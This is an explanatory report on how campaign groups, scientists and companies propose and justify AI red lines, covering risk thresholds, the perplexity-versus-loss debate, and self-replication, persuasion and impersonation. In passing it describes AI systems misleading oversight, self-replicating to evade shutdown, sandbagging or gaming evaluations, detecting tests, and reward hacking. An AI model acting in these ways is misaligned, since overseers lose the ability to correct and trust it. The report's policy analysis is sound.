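# How civil society and academic networks identify AI red lines

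## What AI red lines are and who proposes them

An AI red line prohibits a specific use or behaviour of artificial intelligence under all circumstances. Campaigners have proposed red lines against leaving nuclear launch decisions to AI, against government scoring of citizens, and against systems that copy themselves without permission. Governments have agreed on few such prohibitions internationally. Most proposals come from non-governmental organisations, universities and groups of scientists, who work out where the limits should lie and try to persuade states to adopt them.

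The idea of red lines is older than AI. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, trace it to international humanitarian law, arms control and the ethics of absolute constraints. The treaties against chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines rest on the view that some risks call for prohibition, however carefully people manage them.

Definitions of AI red lines differ in scope. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, an open letter launched in September 2025, define them as internationally agreed prohibitions between states on uses or behaviours "deemed too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". Read literally, this would exclude a ban in a single country or region, yet the organisers count the European Union's domestic bans among existing red lines. An essay on the OECD's AI policy website, *AI governance through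 global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, has a wider definition that also covers "unethical" uses and behaviours. The difference matters for practices such as governments scoring their citizens, which may never cause a catastrophe. Under a definition based only on danger, opponents would have to argue that scoring is dangerous, when their real objection is that it is wrong.

A workable red line also has to be precise. In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, nine experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, ask for three properties: the prohibited behaviour is clear enough to measure, a violation is obviously a severe harm, and the rule applies the same way everywhere. They admit that several of their own candidates fall short. For example, whether a system has given useful advice on weapons of mass destruction depends partly on what the user already knew,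 and defamation law varies between countries. The essay on the OECD's website contrasts self-replication, which involves identifiable actions, with "power-seeking", which might describe anything from a persuasive answer to a request for more computing power. It suggests defining what is clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable, then using case studies to shrink the grey area in between.

### Uses, behaviours and capabilities

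A use red line limits what people and organisations may do with AI. For instance, a ban on mass surveillance in public spaces prohibits police forces and companies from using an AI system to track passers-by, even if the system is able to do so.

A behaviour red line limits what the AI system itself may do, whatever its user asks for. In the World Economic Forum group's example, an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks with some independence) must not spy on people through webcams, even if doing so would help it with a legitimate request.

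A prohibition can also target a capability, meaning something a system is able to do, whether or not anyone uses it. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) records a proposal from a meeting of experts in London that AI systems open to the public must not be able to generate child sexual abuse material. Many such proposals rely on a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a restriction begins to apply.

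The same harm can fall under more than one heading. The essay on the OECD's website treats AI-generated abuse material as a forbidden use, while the experts in London treated it as a forbidden capability. The choice determines who is responsible for a breach, because a ban on the use applies to the person who makes the images and a ban on the capability applies to the company that released the model. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* has only two headings, uses and behaviours, so it lists a ban on developing systems "capable of" replicating themselves under behaviours, although the wording describes a capability.

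The World Economic Forum group expects red lines on uses to be enforced through penalties after the fact, as most rules on human conduct are. For red lines on behaviours, it expects design requirements, testing and certification before a system goes into service, with penalties as a supplement. A developer might have to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe for a given purpose. These checks come beforehand because some harms, such as people losing the ability to correct or shut down an AI system, would leave nobody able to enforce penalties.

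It is doubtful that developers could pass such a test. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* concedes that for many systems built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, "probably they cannot". The inner workings of these models are opaque, and they learn by imitating human text, which includes plenty of unsafe conduct. Users also search for jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards, so a low average error rate is weak evidence of safety. The paper still argues that regulators should base the standard on what people need protection from, as they do with nuclear plants, and that developers who cannot meet it must redesign their systems. Applied literally, this argument would keep many current products off the market, a much larger demand than the phrase "red line" suggests.

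Lawmakers have mostly chosen the easier target, which is to ban uses of AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined civilian rules in places that host no developer of the most advanced models, which excludes the United States and China. It found 90 prohibitions on uses, 24 on capabilities and 13 on outcomes, meaning specified harmful results regardless of design or intent. It dropped the usual division into uses and behaviours because legislatures overwhelmingly regulate the conduct of people and companies, so nearly every law would have been classed under "uses". Evaluators can test for a capability before release, but authorities can enforce a ban on a use only after someone has broken it.

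### Moratoriums, high-risk rules and company thresholds

People often use the term "red line" for several other kinds of rule that resemble one. Schwab and colleagues sort prohibitions into absolute bans, conditional bans, moratoriums and restrictions. Only an absolute ban fully fits the definition of a red line.

UN News' *Urgent action needed over artificial intelligence risks to human rights* (2021) reported that Michelle Bachelet, then the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, called in September 2021 for moratoriums on the sale and use of AI systems until adequate safeguards existed, and for bans on applications that cannot comply with international human rights law. EPIC's *UN Calls for Moratorium on Harmful AI, Establishment of Data Protection Legislation* (2021) quotes her condition that the moratoriums would last "unless and until" those safeguards were in place. A suspended system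 could therefore return once its makers had solved the problem, but a ban would remain because no safeguard could make the application lawful.

Specialists also blur this distinction. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposed treaties, describes a group of proposals under which development above some threshold would be "unconditionally prohibited". But one of its two examples, a scheme by Cass-Beggs and others, would lift the prohibition once adequate safety and control mechanisms become available, which makes it a moratorium, though possibly a very long one.

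Unlike a red line, a "high-risk" category permits an activity and attaches conditions to it. The EU AI Act contains a short list of banned practices and a longer list of high-risk ones. While the law was being prepared, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen drew the same distinction in a letter to members of the European Parliament. According to *Civil society calls for stronger protections for fundamental rights* (2021), by the digital rights network European Digital Rights (EDRi), she promised mandatory rules for all high-risk systems and stronger measures for applications incompatible with fundamental rights. Exceptions to a ban can move a practice from the banned list to the high-risk list. In an open letter about a leaked draft of the law, EDRi (2021) objected that the exceptions were broad enough to undermine "the very principle of a prohibition".

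Companies that build advanced AI set their own thresholds. Jackson and colleagues explain that when a model reaches a capability named in a company's safety framework, the company has to take protective steps, such as pausing deployment or tightening information security. Under OpenAI's framework, as the organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* quote it, the company would halt development above a critical level of cyber-offence capability until it has specified adequate safeguards. This rule is again conditional, and the company writes it, decides when it applies and can revise it.

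Some company limits look like red lines in form. McGill University's *AI red lines* (2026) describes how the developer Anthropic refused to give the US military unrestricted access to its models and ruled out their use for mass surveillance of citizens and for fully autonomous weapons without human oversight. These are use red lines, but they bind only Anthropic's customers, and an army can look for another supplier.

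*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses "red line" even more loosely, to mean a threshold that triggers a large response from developers or governments, which need not be a ban. When a survey or statement reports support for "red lines", it helps to check which meaning the respondents had in mind.

### Why non-governmental groups took up the task

An early attempt to set AI red lines failed in an expert group that the European Commission appointed in 2018 to write ethics guidelines for AI. *No red lines*, by Klöver and Fanta, reconstructs the episode from interviews with members. The group asked the philosopher Thomas Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the retailer Zalando, to define non-negotiable values. The two held several workshops and produced a list that included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens,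 automated identification by face recognition, and AI systems that conceal what they are. Industry members then successfully pressed for the term "red lines" to be removed from the whole document.

The expert group's membership made it likely that the red lines would be dropped. Of the 52 experts, 23 came from companies and three from lobbying associations, compared with four specialists in ethics and ten organisations working on consumer protection and civil rights. In slides dated 19 March 2019, Metzinger (2019) noted that no non-negotiable red lines remained. The finished guidelines appeared on 8 April (Ó Fathaigh, 2019, *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*).

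This account comes largely from people who lost the argument, and the head of Digitaleurope, the lobbying association they blamed most, declined to comment. Resistance came from academics as well as industry. Metzinger and others had drafted a section on long-term risks, such as systems that become intelligent enough to act independently. Klöver and Fanta report that two academics in the group, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw if those concerns stayed in, and that the section shrank to a footnote. Metzinger concluded that the debate should move to the universities, where it could be independent, and that binding rules were necessary in any case.

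Rivalry between states also makes it harder for governments to propose common limits on AI. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* describes existing rules as fragmented, mostly national or regional, and often voluntary, and argues that competition for leadership in AI rewards speed over safety. A government that bans something alone may fear that the work will move abroad. Campaign groups and scientists have no industry to lose, so they can propose a common limit more easily. They cannot enact one, however, so much of their effort goes into persuasion.

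These groups come from two traditions. Groups in the human rights tradition start with people's existing legal rights and ask which uses of AI violate them. In January 2021, EDRi's *Civil society calls for AI red lines* demanded limits on biometric mass surveillance, on systems that infer people's most sensitive characteristics, and on AI that obstructs access to health care or justice. Its signatories included Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and organisations representing Roma, migrants and disabled people. Groups in the catastrophic risk tradition start with the worst possible outcomes, such as an engineered pandemic or a loss of control over AI systems, and ask what would prevent them. They tend to favour limits on behaviours and capabilities, because the damage may be irreversible by the time anyone punishes a misuse.

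Red lines to protect rights and those to prevent catastrophe were never wholly separate. The *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018), from a civil society coalition called The Public Voice, would protect rights by forbidding secret profiling and any general-purpose government score for citizens. They would also oblige an institution to terminate an AI system once human control of it is no longer possible. Scientists worried about catastrophe later made similar requests.

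### The groups and the bodies they address

The Future Society and the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) jointly manage the Global Call campaign. The Future Society is a non-profit that works on AI policy and convenes the Athens Roundtable, a recurring meeting on AI and the rule of law. CeSIA is based in Paris. *The time for AI self-regulation is over* (Pillay, 2025) reported that CeSIA's executive director, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, publicly promoted the Global Call.

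Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) holds conferences for researchers and policymakers, including one at UNESCO's headquarters in Paris in February 2026. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together senior Chinese and Western scientists and have issued joint statements, including one that proposed red lines. Article 19, a London-based human rights organisation named after an article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, defends freedom of expression.

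Some of these groups share people. The signatory list of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* names Mark Nitzberg as executive director of CHAI, interim executive director of IASEAI and one of the campaign's organisers. Agreement between these organisations is therefore weaker evidence than the number of organisations signing a letter might suggest.

Their proposals go mainly to four intergovernmental bodies:

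- UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in 2021 and runs a network of civil society and academic groups that has a subgroup on red lines.
- The OECD, an organisation of mostly high-income states, tracks national AI policies and AI incidents. It also publishes outside contributors on its AI website, with a disclaimer that their opinions are not its own.
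- The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum where governments discuss AI rules with scientists, companies and civil society.
- The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence about the technology for governments.

Civil society and academic networks cannot impose a prohibition on a company, but they can recommend one, supply evidence for it, or bring together the states that could make it law.

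### Chronology

- **23 October 2018:** Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence, from The Public Voice
- **8 April 2019:** ethics guidelines of the European Commission's expert group
- **12 January 2021:** open letter on red lines from EDRi and 61 other organisations
- **November 2021:** UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI
- **March 2024:** IDAIS statement in Beijing
- **1 August 2024:** entry into force of the EU AI Act
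- **22 September 2025:** launch of the Global Call
- **21 September 2026:** "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", a statement by political leaders, covered in Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026)

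## Choosing red lines by severity of risk

Safety researchers choose red lines mostly by the severity of the harm they want to prevent. They also apply other tests, because some terrible outcomes are hard to define, check for, or get rival governments to discuss. The tests sometimes conflict.

### Criteria for a red line

In a November 2025 research agenda, CeSIA, which jointly runs the Global Call campaign, recommends concentrating on severe international risks, arguing that some red lines could do more harm than good. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* covers a wider range of risks. Its signatories warn of both engineered pandemics and mass unemployment, and it is hard to see what a prohibition on mass unemployment would forbid.

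A risk's international reach matters as much as its severity. A legislature can deal with a harm that stays inside its country's borders, but no national ban protects a country from a pathogen or malicious program released abroad.

CeSIA also gives weight to irreversibility. It does not count on a sharp transition between present models and superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), or on a big accident to serve as a warning. People could pass a point of no return without noticing, so a useful red line has to come before that point. Such a line will often forbid something that has not yet hurt anyone, which is awkward for campaigners.

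The three properties that the World Economic Forum group set out in March 2025 (clarity, obvious unacceptability and universality) mostly concern how well a rule would work. The group also wanted compliance to be difficult. It thought a good red line should force developers to monitor the whole system and test it rigorously, not just filter a chatbot's output. This requirement makes sense only because the group hoped to raise engineering standards across the industry, since a rule that is easy to follow can still prevent a great deal of harm.

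The call for verifiability comes from the Global Call campaign. *'Red Lines' call to regulate AI could complicate enterprise compliance* quotes the campaign as wanting any treaty to include a clear list of prohibitions and auditable verification, and the campaign's FAQ suggests that an international technical body could do the checking. CeSIA treats verification as unsolved because no one has yet found methods that show a developer is complying without exposing trade secrets or weakening security.

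CeSIA also suggests looking for capabilities that rival states fear, using public statements and military doctrine as evidence. A government has more reason to keep a prohibition if the banned outcome would harm it no matter who caused it. Loss of control over an AI system fits this description well, but offensive hacking fits poorly because states want their own hacking tools even though they fear their rivals'.

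Neither CeSIA nor the World Economic Forum group ranks these criteria, so the criteria are little help to someone who has to choose between a grave but vague danger and a smaller, well-defined one.

### Zeng's framework

A group at two Beijing institutions, led by the AI researcher Yi Zeng, tried to find a firmer basis for choosing red lines. In *Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks*, Zeng, Guan and colleagues object that the five red lines in the IDAIS statement of March 2024 look "somewhat ad hoc". They argue that the scientists named pressing concerns without a theory to explain or justify the list.

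Their own theory begins with a way of measuring disasters. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had classified risks by severity and scope, and Zeng and colleagues split scope in two. This gives three dimensions:

- **Involvement** is the proportion of humanity that the event affects.
- **Persistency** is the time people need to get back to normal.
- **Intensity** is the level of harm to those affected.

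A day-long worldwide internet outage would affect nearly everyone, but briefly and mostly mildly. An explosion at a chemical plant would affect a few people severely. An existential risk is at the maximum in the number of people affected, duration and severity, and the framework applies only to risks of this kind.

The framework also applies only where AI is the direct cause. Zeng and colleagues exclude a war that one country starts to halt another's progress in AI, and a catastrophe that happens because people gave up on AI and lacked its help. They also exclude the case of a man who mistakes a chatbot's neutral analysis for approval of his plan to destroy humanity. These exclusions keep the theory simple, but the first leaves out a danger that an agreement between states could plausibly reduce.

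The next step is to model how a catastrophe unfolds. A triggering event, inside or outside the system, causes a critical failure. The failed system starts to do harm, which then escalates until it threatens human existence. Each phase calls for a different protection. People can filter out dangerous triggers, detect and contain failures quickly, or put obstacles in the way of escalation to gain time to respond.

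From this model the group arrives at four proposed red lines:

1. AI must not bypass or mislead human oversight. This protects people's ability to react quickly to a failure.
2. AI must not help anyone carry out actions aimed at whole populations without their consent, such as mass surveillance or manipulation. This removes a class of triggers. The group's example is a person who gains control of every self-driving car.
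3. AI must not change the operating rules of infrastructure, such as power grids, financial systems and the internet, unless human operators authorise it. This slows escalation.
4. AI must not independently research technologies that pose substantial risks to humanity or lack clear benefits for it, such as weapons of mass destruction.

Zeng and colleagues show that all five IDAIS lines fit under these headings. For instance, deception and power-seeking both fall under the line on oversight. Their mapping also shows that the IDAIS list left out actions against whole populations.

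However, the red lines follow less closely from the theory than it suggests, because the same three phases could justify many other lists. A ban on self-replication would also slow escalation, but this list covers it only indirectly, under infrastructure and research. The headings are also broad enough to cover almost any proposal, which makes their fit with the IDAIS lines less impressive. The fourth line would fail the World Economic Forum group's test of clarity, because much basic research has no clear benefit when it begins. Zeng and colleagues concede that all four lines need refinement. They note, for example, that an AI system could gain undue influence over the public through social media while obeying every rule of the internet.

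The framework also measures how bad an outcome would be, but not how likely it is. It therefore gives the same rating to two systems that could each contribute to the same catastrophe, even if one is a thousand times more likely to do so.

### From a tolerable risk to a capability threshold

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long accounted for the likelihood of harm by stating how much risk is too much. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), of the research institute Centre for the Governance of AI, apply this practice to AI in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*.

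Their method has two main steps. Regulators or companies first set a risk threshold, which pairs a harm with the highest likelihood they will accept. They then build a risk model, which maps how an AI capability could lead to that harm, and use it to find the capability threshold, the level of ability at which the estimated risk would exceed the risk threshold. Evaluators can test a system directly against the capability threshold, which is much easier than estimating the probability of a disaster before every release.

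Koessler and colleagues found that companies tended to skip the first step, asking whether a capability could cause large-scale harm but giving little attention to how likely that harm was. This can make thresholds needlessly strict, because attackers may have no access to the system and society may improve its defences.

A company that has just spent heavily on a model has a strong incentive to find its measured risk acceptable. Fixing the tolerable risk in advance also makes that harder. Choosing the limit is still a value judgement about how to weigh harms against benefits, how much to spend on safety and what to do about uncertainty, so Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set it.

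### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a society will accept a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that somebody carries out a certain kind of mass-casualty attack. Ten groups attempt it each year. Without AI, each attempt has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of success.

When the probabilities are this small, the yearly risk is roughly the number of attempts times the unaided success rate times the uplift from AI. Without AI, the risk is 10 × 1/1,000,000, or 1 in 100,000. That is a tenth of the limit, so a model would cross the red line if it multiplied each group's chance of success by more than ten.

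Now suppose there are 100 attempts a year. The unaided risk is then already 1 in 10,000, which is the whole allowance, so no uplift is tolerable.

| Attempts a year | Unaided success rate per attempt | Yearly risk without AI | Largest tolerable uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 100-fold |
| 10 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | tenfold |
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | none |
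| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | none |

The limit is the same in every row. Where the line falls depends on how many people try such attacks and how often they would succeed unaided, and nobody knows either figure. Terrorists do not report failed attempts, and successful attacks have hardly ever happened, so there is no reliable success rate. A tenfold error, which would be unremarkable for such a quantity, is the difference between a rule that permits substantial uplift and one that permits none.

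The red line also depends on other assumptions. The example assumes that AI doesn't change the number of attempts, but a helpful model might encourage more people to try. If it doubled the attempts from ten to twenty, the tolerable uplift per attempt would fall from tenfold to fivefold. The limit might also apply only to the risk that AI adds. With 100 attempts, a society could then accept a model that doubled the success rate, because the added risk would be exactly 1 in 10,000.

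Better data may not become available. Jackson and colleagues point out that attackers increasingly use AI in ways outsiders cannot see, which makes the baseline without AI harder to observe. Researchers may have to recruit volunteers and compare their performance with and without AI. Such a study can estimate uplift on a task, but not how many people want to carry out an attack. Jackson and colleagues also note that "meaningful uplift", a common phrase in existing thresholds for biological weapons, has no numerical definition that would allow consistent enforcement.

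### What other industries tolerate

Civil aviation has a much stricter limit than the invented one of 1 in 10,000 a year. Koessler and colleagues cite US guidance that the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. At that rate, an activity that ran for all 8,760 hours of every year would fail about once in 114,000 years, which makes the aviation limit about eleven times stricter. Even ten unaided attempts a year would slightly exceed it, so no uplift would be acceptable.

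CeSIA wants existential risks from AI to be held to at least the safety standard used in aviation. The comparison is inexact because aviation regulators measure risk per flight hour, and AI has no agreed equivalent. Even so, the aviation standard is probably too lenient for AI, since an air crash kills hundreds of people at most and the outcomes that worry CeSIA could kill billions.

The UK's nuclear regulator uses two limits for the yearly risk of death that a plant poses to a member of the public. It calls a risk above 1 in 10,000 "unacceptable" and one below 1 in 1,000,000 "broadly acceptable". Between these limits is a middle zone, which many industries also have, where an operator may proceed after reducing the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. An AI red line corresponds only to the upper limit, while the middle zone resembles the conditions that lawmakers attach to high-risk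 AI.

Aviation and nuclear engineers can support their figures because they can specify most of the ways a part might fail and test for them. Jackson and colleagues stress that this is not possible for general-purpose AI, which operates in open-ended settings. An AI company that adopted the one-in-a-billion figure today could not show that it had met it.

Koessler and colleagues consider present risk estimates too unreliable to determine whether a model should be released. They recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds, with risk thresholds as one input in setting them. Their method is therefore more useful for exposing assumptions than for producing a defensible number. Two experts who disagree about a red line can at least find out whether they disagree about how much risk is tolerable, how many attackers there are, or how powerful the model is.

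### The burden of proof

When nobody knows the inputs to a risk estimate, whether an AI system is released depends largely on who has to prove what. Release is more likely if a regulator must show that the system is too dangerous, and delay is more likely if the developer must show that it is safe enough.

Most scientists who propose red lines want developers to bear the burden of proof. In its Beijing statement, IDAIS called on developers to demonstrate convincingly that their systems will not cross the lines, through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. The World Economic Forum group asked for "high-confidence guarantees" similar to those expected in nuclear energy and aviation, and described formal proof as the gold standard for software. Under this principle, a developer in the invented example who could not show that the attempts numbered closer to ten than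 to a hundred could not release a model with any uplift.

Putting the burden of proof on developers leaves a practical problem, because they would also supply the risk estimates. Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds may give companies an incentive to produce artificially low estimates. That incentive is strongest when a developer has to prove safety, so the requirement protects the public only if someone independent can check the proof.

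### Objections to drawing a line

Self-improvement is the standard example of a danger with no natural boundary. AI companies already use AI to write code, design hardware and run evaluations. AI's role could grow gradually until a system develops its successor without help, and any cut-off before that point looks arbitrary. A ban on "fully autonomous" self-improvement would also be easy to evade, since a company could have an employee approve the system's decisions without examining them.

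CeSIA answers the first part of this objection by arguing that gradual change is a reason to set red lines. People will keep accepting the next small step unless they have committed in advance to stopping somewhere. Speed limits are arbitrary in the same sense, but few people think that is a reason to abolish them. A cut-off has to fall before the level of danger that everyone agrees is unacceptable, and people have to be able to tell when someone has passed it, but it does not have to mark a sudden change in danger.

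That last condition is harder to meet. Anthropic's safety framework contains a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which the version that CeSIA quoted in 2025 defined as two years of average progress within one year. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, published a study of Anthropic's internal data. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate. Although METR had unusually deep access, its estimate had a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, which extended well below and well above the threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish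 agreed with many of the findings but wrote that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's research.

A second objection is that people may draw the line too early and forbid harmless systems. CeSIA itself gives the example of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI was initially afraid to release. At the time, a ban on models at the level of its successor, GPT-3, would have looked prudent, but CeSIA now thinks it would probably have been a mistake. CeSIA still defends the original caution as reasonable given the evidence then available, but worries that people will stop listening to campaigners who raise false alarms.

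As one remedy, CeSIA suggests that laws on red lines include a procedure for updating the technical definitions as the science develops. A ban on helping people build biological weapons could then stay fixed while experts revised the test for "helping". However, an industry that wants a looser test could lobby those experts. The argument for accepting some false alarms is that a society that bans a harmless model loses its benefits only until it lifts the ban, but a society that allows a dangerous one may have no chance to correct the mistake. This argument is convincing for pandemics and loss of control, but much less so for harms that people can repair.

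### Measurable proxies and the dispute over perplexity

The third objection is that nobody can observe danger directly, so a workable red line usually relies on a proxy measure, which companies can satisfy without reducing the danger. Economists call this Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

Regulators began with training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. The EU AI Act presumes extra risk above 10²⁵ operations, and a US executive order, since revoked, set its threshold at 10²⁶. Koessler and colleagues called compute a "very imperfect proxy", suitable only for deciding which models deserve a closer look. It has become less reliable even for that purpose. According to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude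 models it had released that year used less than 10²⁶ operations, so a filter at the American threshold would have missed them.

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist recommended a different measure, perplexity, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next word or fragment of a word in text it has not seen, and a lower value is better. Pachocki proposed common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", that developers would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. Because these limits would be temporary, they would be a moratorium rather than a red line.

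Perplexity is attractive as a safety metric because it has tracked progress at OpenAI in a single number. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives the company's log-perplexity figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics, and Pachocki expected further transformative abilities between about 0.68 and 0.7, but did not know what they would be. This is a weakness in a safety limit, because nobody can tell from the score whether the next improvement will help people write proofs or build weapons.

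Pachocki acknowledged other weaknesses. Developers train and test on different data, and reasoning step by step before answering makes a model more capable without changing its perplexity. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* noted that he named neither a first limit nor a date. Microsoft has published a comparable score, 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, but Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that it could do so only because it had access to OpenAI's test data and splits text into fragments the same way OpenAI does.

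On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, included the idea in a wider proposal to limit how far AI may exceed human ability. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that they want developers to show adequate safeguards before building more powerful systems. IDAIS asked for a similar burden of proof in 2024, but under this proposal the companies would agree the terms among themselves.

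Anthropic replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the company's loss figures and praised loss as a research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that loss describes only the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text. Much of a model's ability comes from the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and receives rewards for good results.

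Kaplan illustrated the point with OpenAI's models and an index of general ability that Anthropic uses internally.

| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Ability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. The first three models have almost the same loss but differ by 22 points in ability.

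The second drawback is an example of Goodhart's law. A developer could adjust its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays as strong. Kaplan thought this would cost almost nothing, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). The third drawback is that a limit on the first stage would push companies to invest more in the second. Kaplan considers the second stage riskier, because a model that practises on badly designed tasks can learn to chase rewards in ways its developers didn't intend. Anthropic has evidence that flawed practice tasks contributed to some of its recent incidents.

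Kaplan's figures are strong evidence against a limit on loss alone, but Pachocki proposed basing limits on "other measurements" as well. The two companies' positions are closer than the exchange suggests. Kaplan would keep loss and add measures of a finished model's general ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He would also place outside auditors inside companies and have companies wait before using a new model to build its successor.

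These additions can also be gamed. A developer can train a model to do well on a known test, or to do badly on one that triggers restrictions, and Kaplan himself cautioned that models are getting better at recognising when they are being tested. Several measures are harder to manipulate than one, and deceiving an auditor inside the company is harder than manipulating a published score. The numerical red lines that some civil society groups want therefore need inspectors to check compliance, and both the numbers and the inspections need revision as training methods change.

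### Three candidates tested

**Unauthorised self-replication** meets most of the criteria. Copies of a system running on unsupervised computers could be impossible to recall, so the harm could be irreversible. The copies would also spread across borders at once over the internet. The World Economic Forum group put self-replication first on its list of examples because it undermines human control, especially if a system is evading attempts to shut it down. Rival states also share an interest in preventing it, since neither side would benefit from a system that nobody controls.

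A ban on self-replication is hard to word because ordinary software copies itself all the time, for instance when a website adds servers to handle heavy traffic, so the prohibition depends on the word "unauthorised". Read strictly, the Global Call's ban on systems "capable of" replicating themselves could cover any AI agent that can move files and rent computing power, even if it never copies itself. A ban on the act itself is clearer but may apply too late. Evaluators can test for the ability in a closed environment. CeSIA cites a 2024 Google DeepMind paper that built a benchmark for it and forecast when models would succeed. The forecast was very uncertain but put most of the probability before the end of the decade.

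**Superhuman persuasion** is potentially as grave and far harder to define. A system that could change the minds of millions of people might decide elections or start conflicts, and it would work across borders. Zeng and colleagues' second line would cover its use to manipulate populations. But an experiment can show that a chatbot persuades better than a human without showing whether it used deceit or good reasons. Some persuasion is also beneficial, as when a doctor's chatbot persuades patients to take their medicine. Human persuaders vary so much that there is no obvious point at which persuasion becomes superhuman. Governments might also fear a rival's propaganda machine and still want one themselves. The candidate does not yet specify what would be prohibited, and it would be stronger as a ban on a particular use, such as covert political campaigns run by AI.

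A ban on **undisclosed impersonation of a human**, by contrast, would be among the easiest to write and enforce, but a selection based on severity and irreversibility would leave it out. The rule would be that an AI system must not pass itself off as a person. Anyone can test a chatbot by asking it what it is, although ghostwritten emails and game characters would need exceptions or careful definitions. The World Economic Forum group associates impersonation with fraud, manipulation, emotional harm and a loss of trust. These harms are serious, and fraud in particular crosses borders, but victims can often recover and no single case approaches a catastrophe. Rival governments also have little reason to fear impersonation as a strategic threat. Metzinger and Bergmann included concealed AI in their list on ethical grounds, which do not depend on an estimate of casualties.

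## Choosing red lines by human rights law

Rights organisations start from rights that people already have, so they do not need to forecast a catastrophe to identify a red line. A state may restrict most of the rights at stake, such as privacy, free expression and peaceful assembly, if the restriction is lawful, necessary and proportionate. Rights groups argue that the state should ban any practice that could never meet those conditions.

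### The lawful, necessary and proportionate test

A restriction on rights is lawful if clear, public rules govern it, so that people can foresee when the authorities may act and officials cannot act arbitrarily. It is necessary if it serves a legitimate aim, such as preventing crime, that less intrusive methods would not achieve. It is proportionate if its benefit justifies the harm to people's rights, including the rights of people not suspected of wrongdoing. The authority seeking the restriction must justify it.

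Courts usually apply this test to one policy or one incident, whereas a red line covers every case in advance. To justify a ban with this test, a rights group has to show that no change in rules, technology or circumstances would alter the result. *The AI Red Line Challenge* (Randolph and Rotenberg, 2024) quotes a similar standard from a 2024 UN resolution, under which states should stop using AI systems that are "impossible to operate" in compliance with human rights law.

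Not every failure is permanent. If a practice fails because the rules are vague, the government can write clearer ones. If it fails because a less restrictive method exists, it may pass later if that method stops working. The best basis for a red line is therefore a failure of proportionality in which the harm comes from the practice itself, not from careless use. European Union law also requires a restriction to respect the "essence" of a right, so a practice that destroys that essence fails whatever its benefits.

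### Live facial recognition, step by step

Rights groups have tried to ban live facial recognition more often than any other practice. In London, police cameras scan the faces of people in a public place and software compares them with a watchlist. According to the High Court of Justice's *Press Summary* (2026) of a case about the practice, the system immediately deletes the biometric data of anyone who does not match. But it has to scan everyone who walks past, and the police accepted in court that this interferes with those people's rights.

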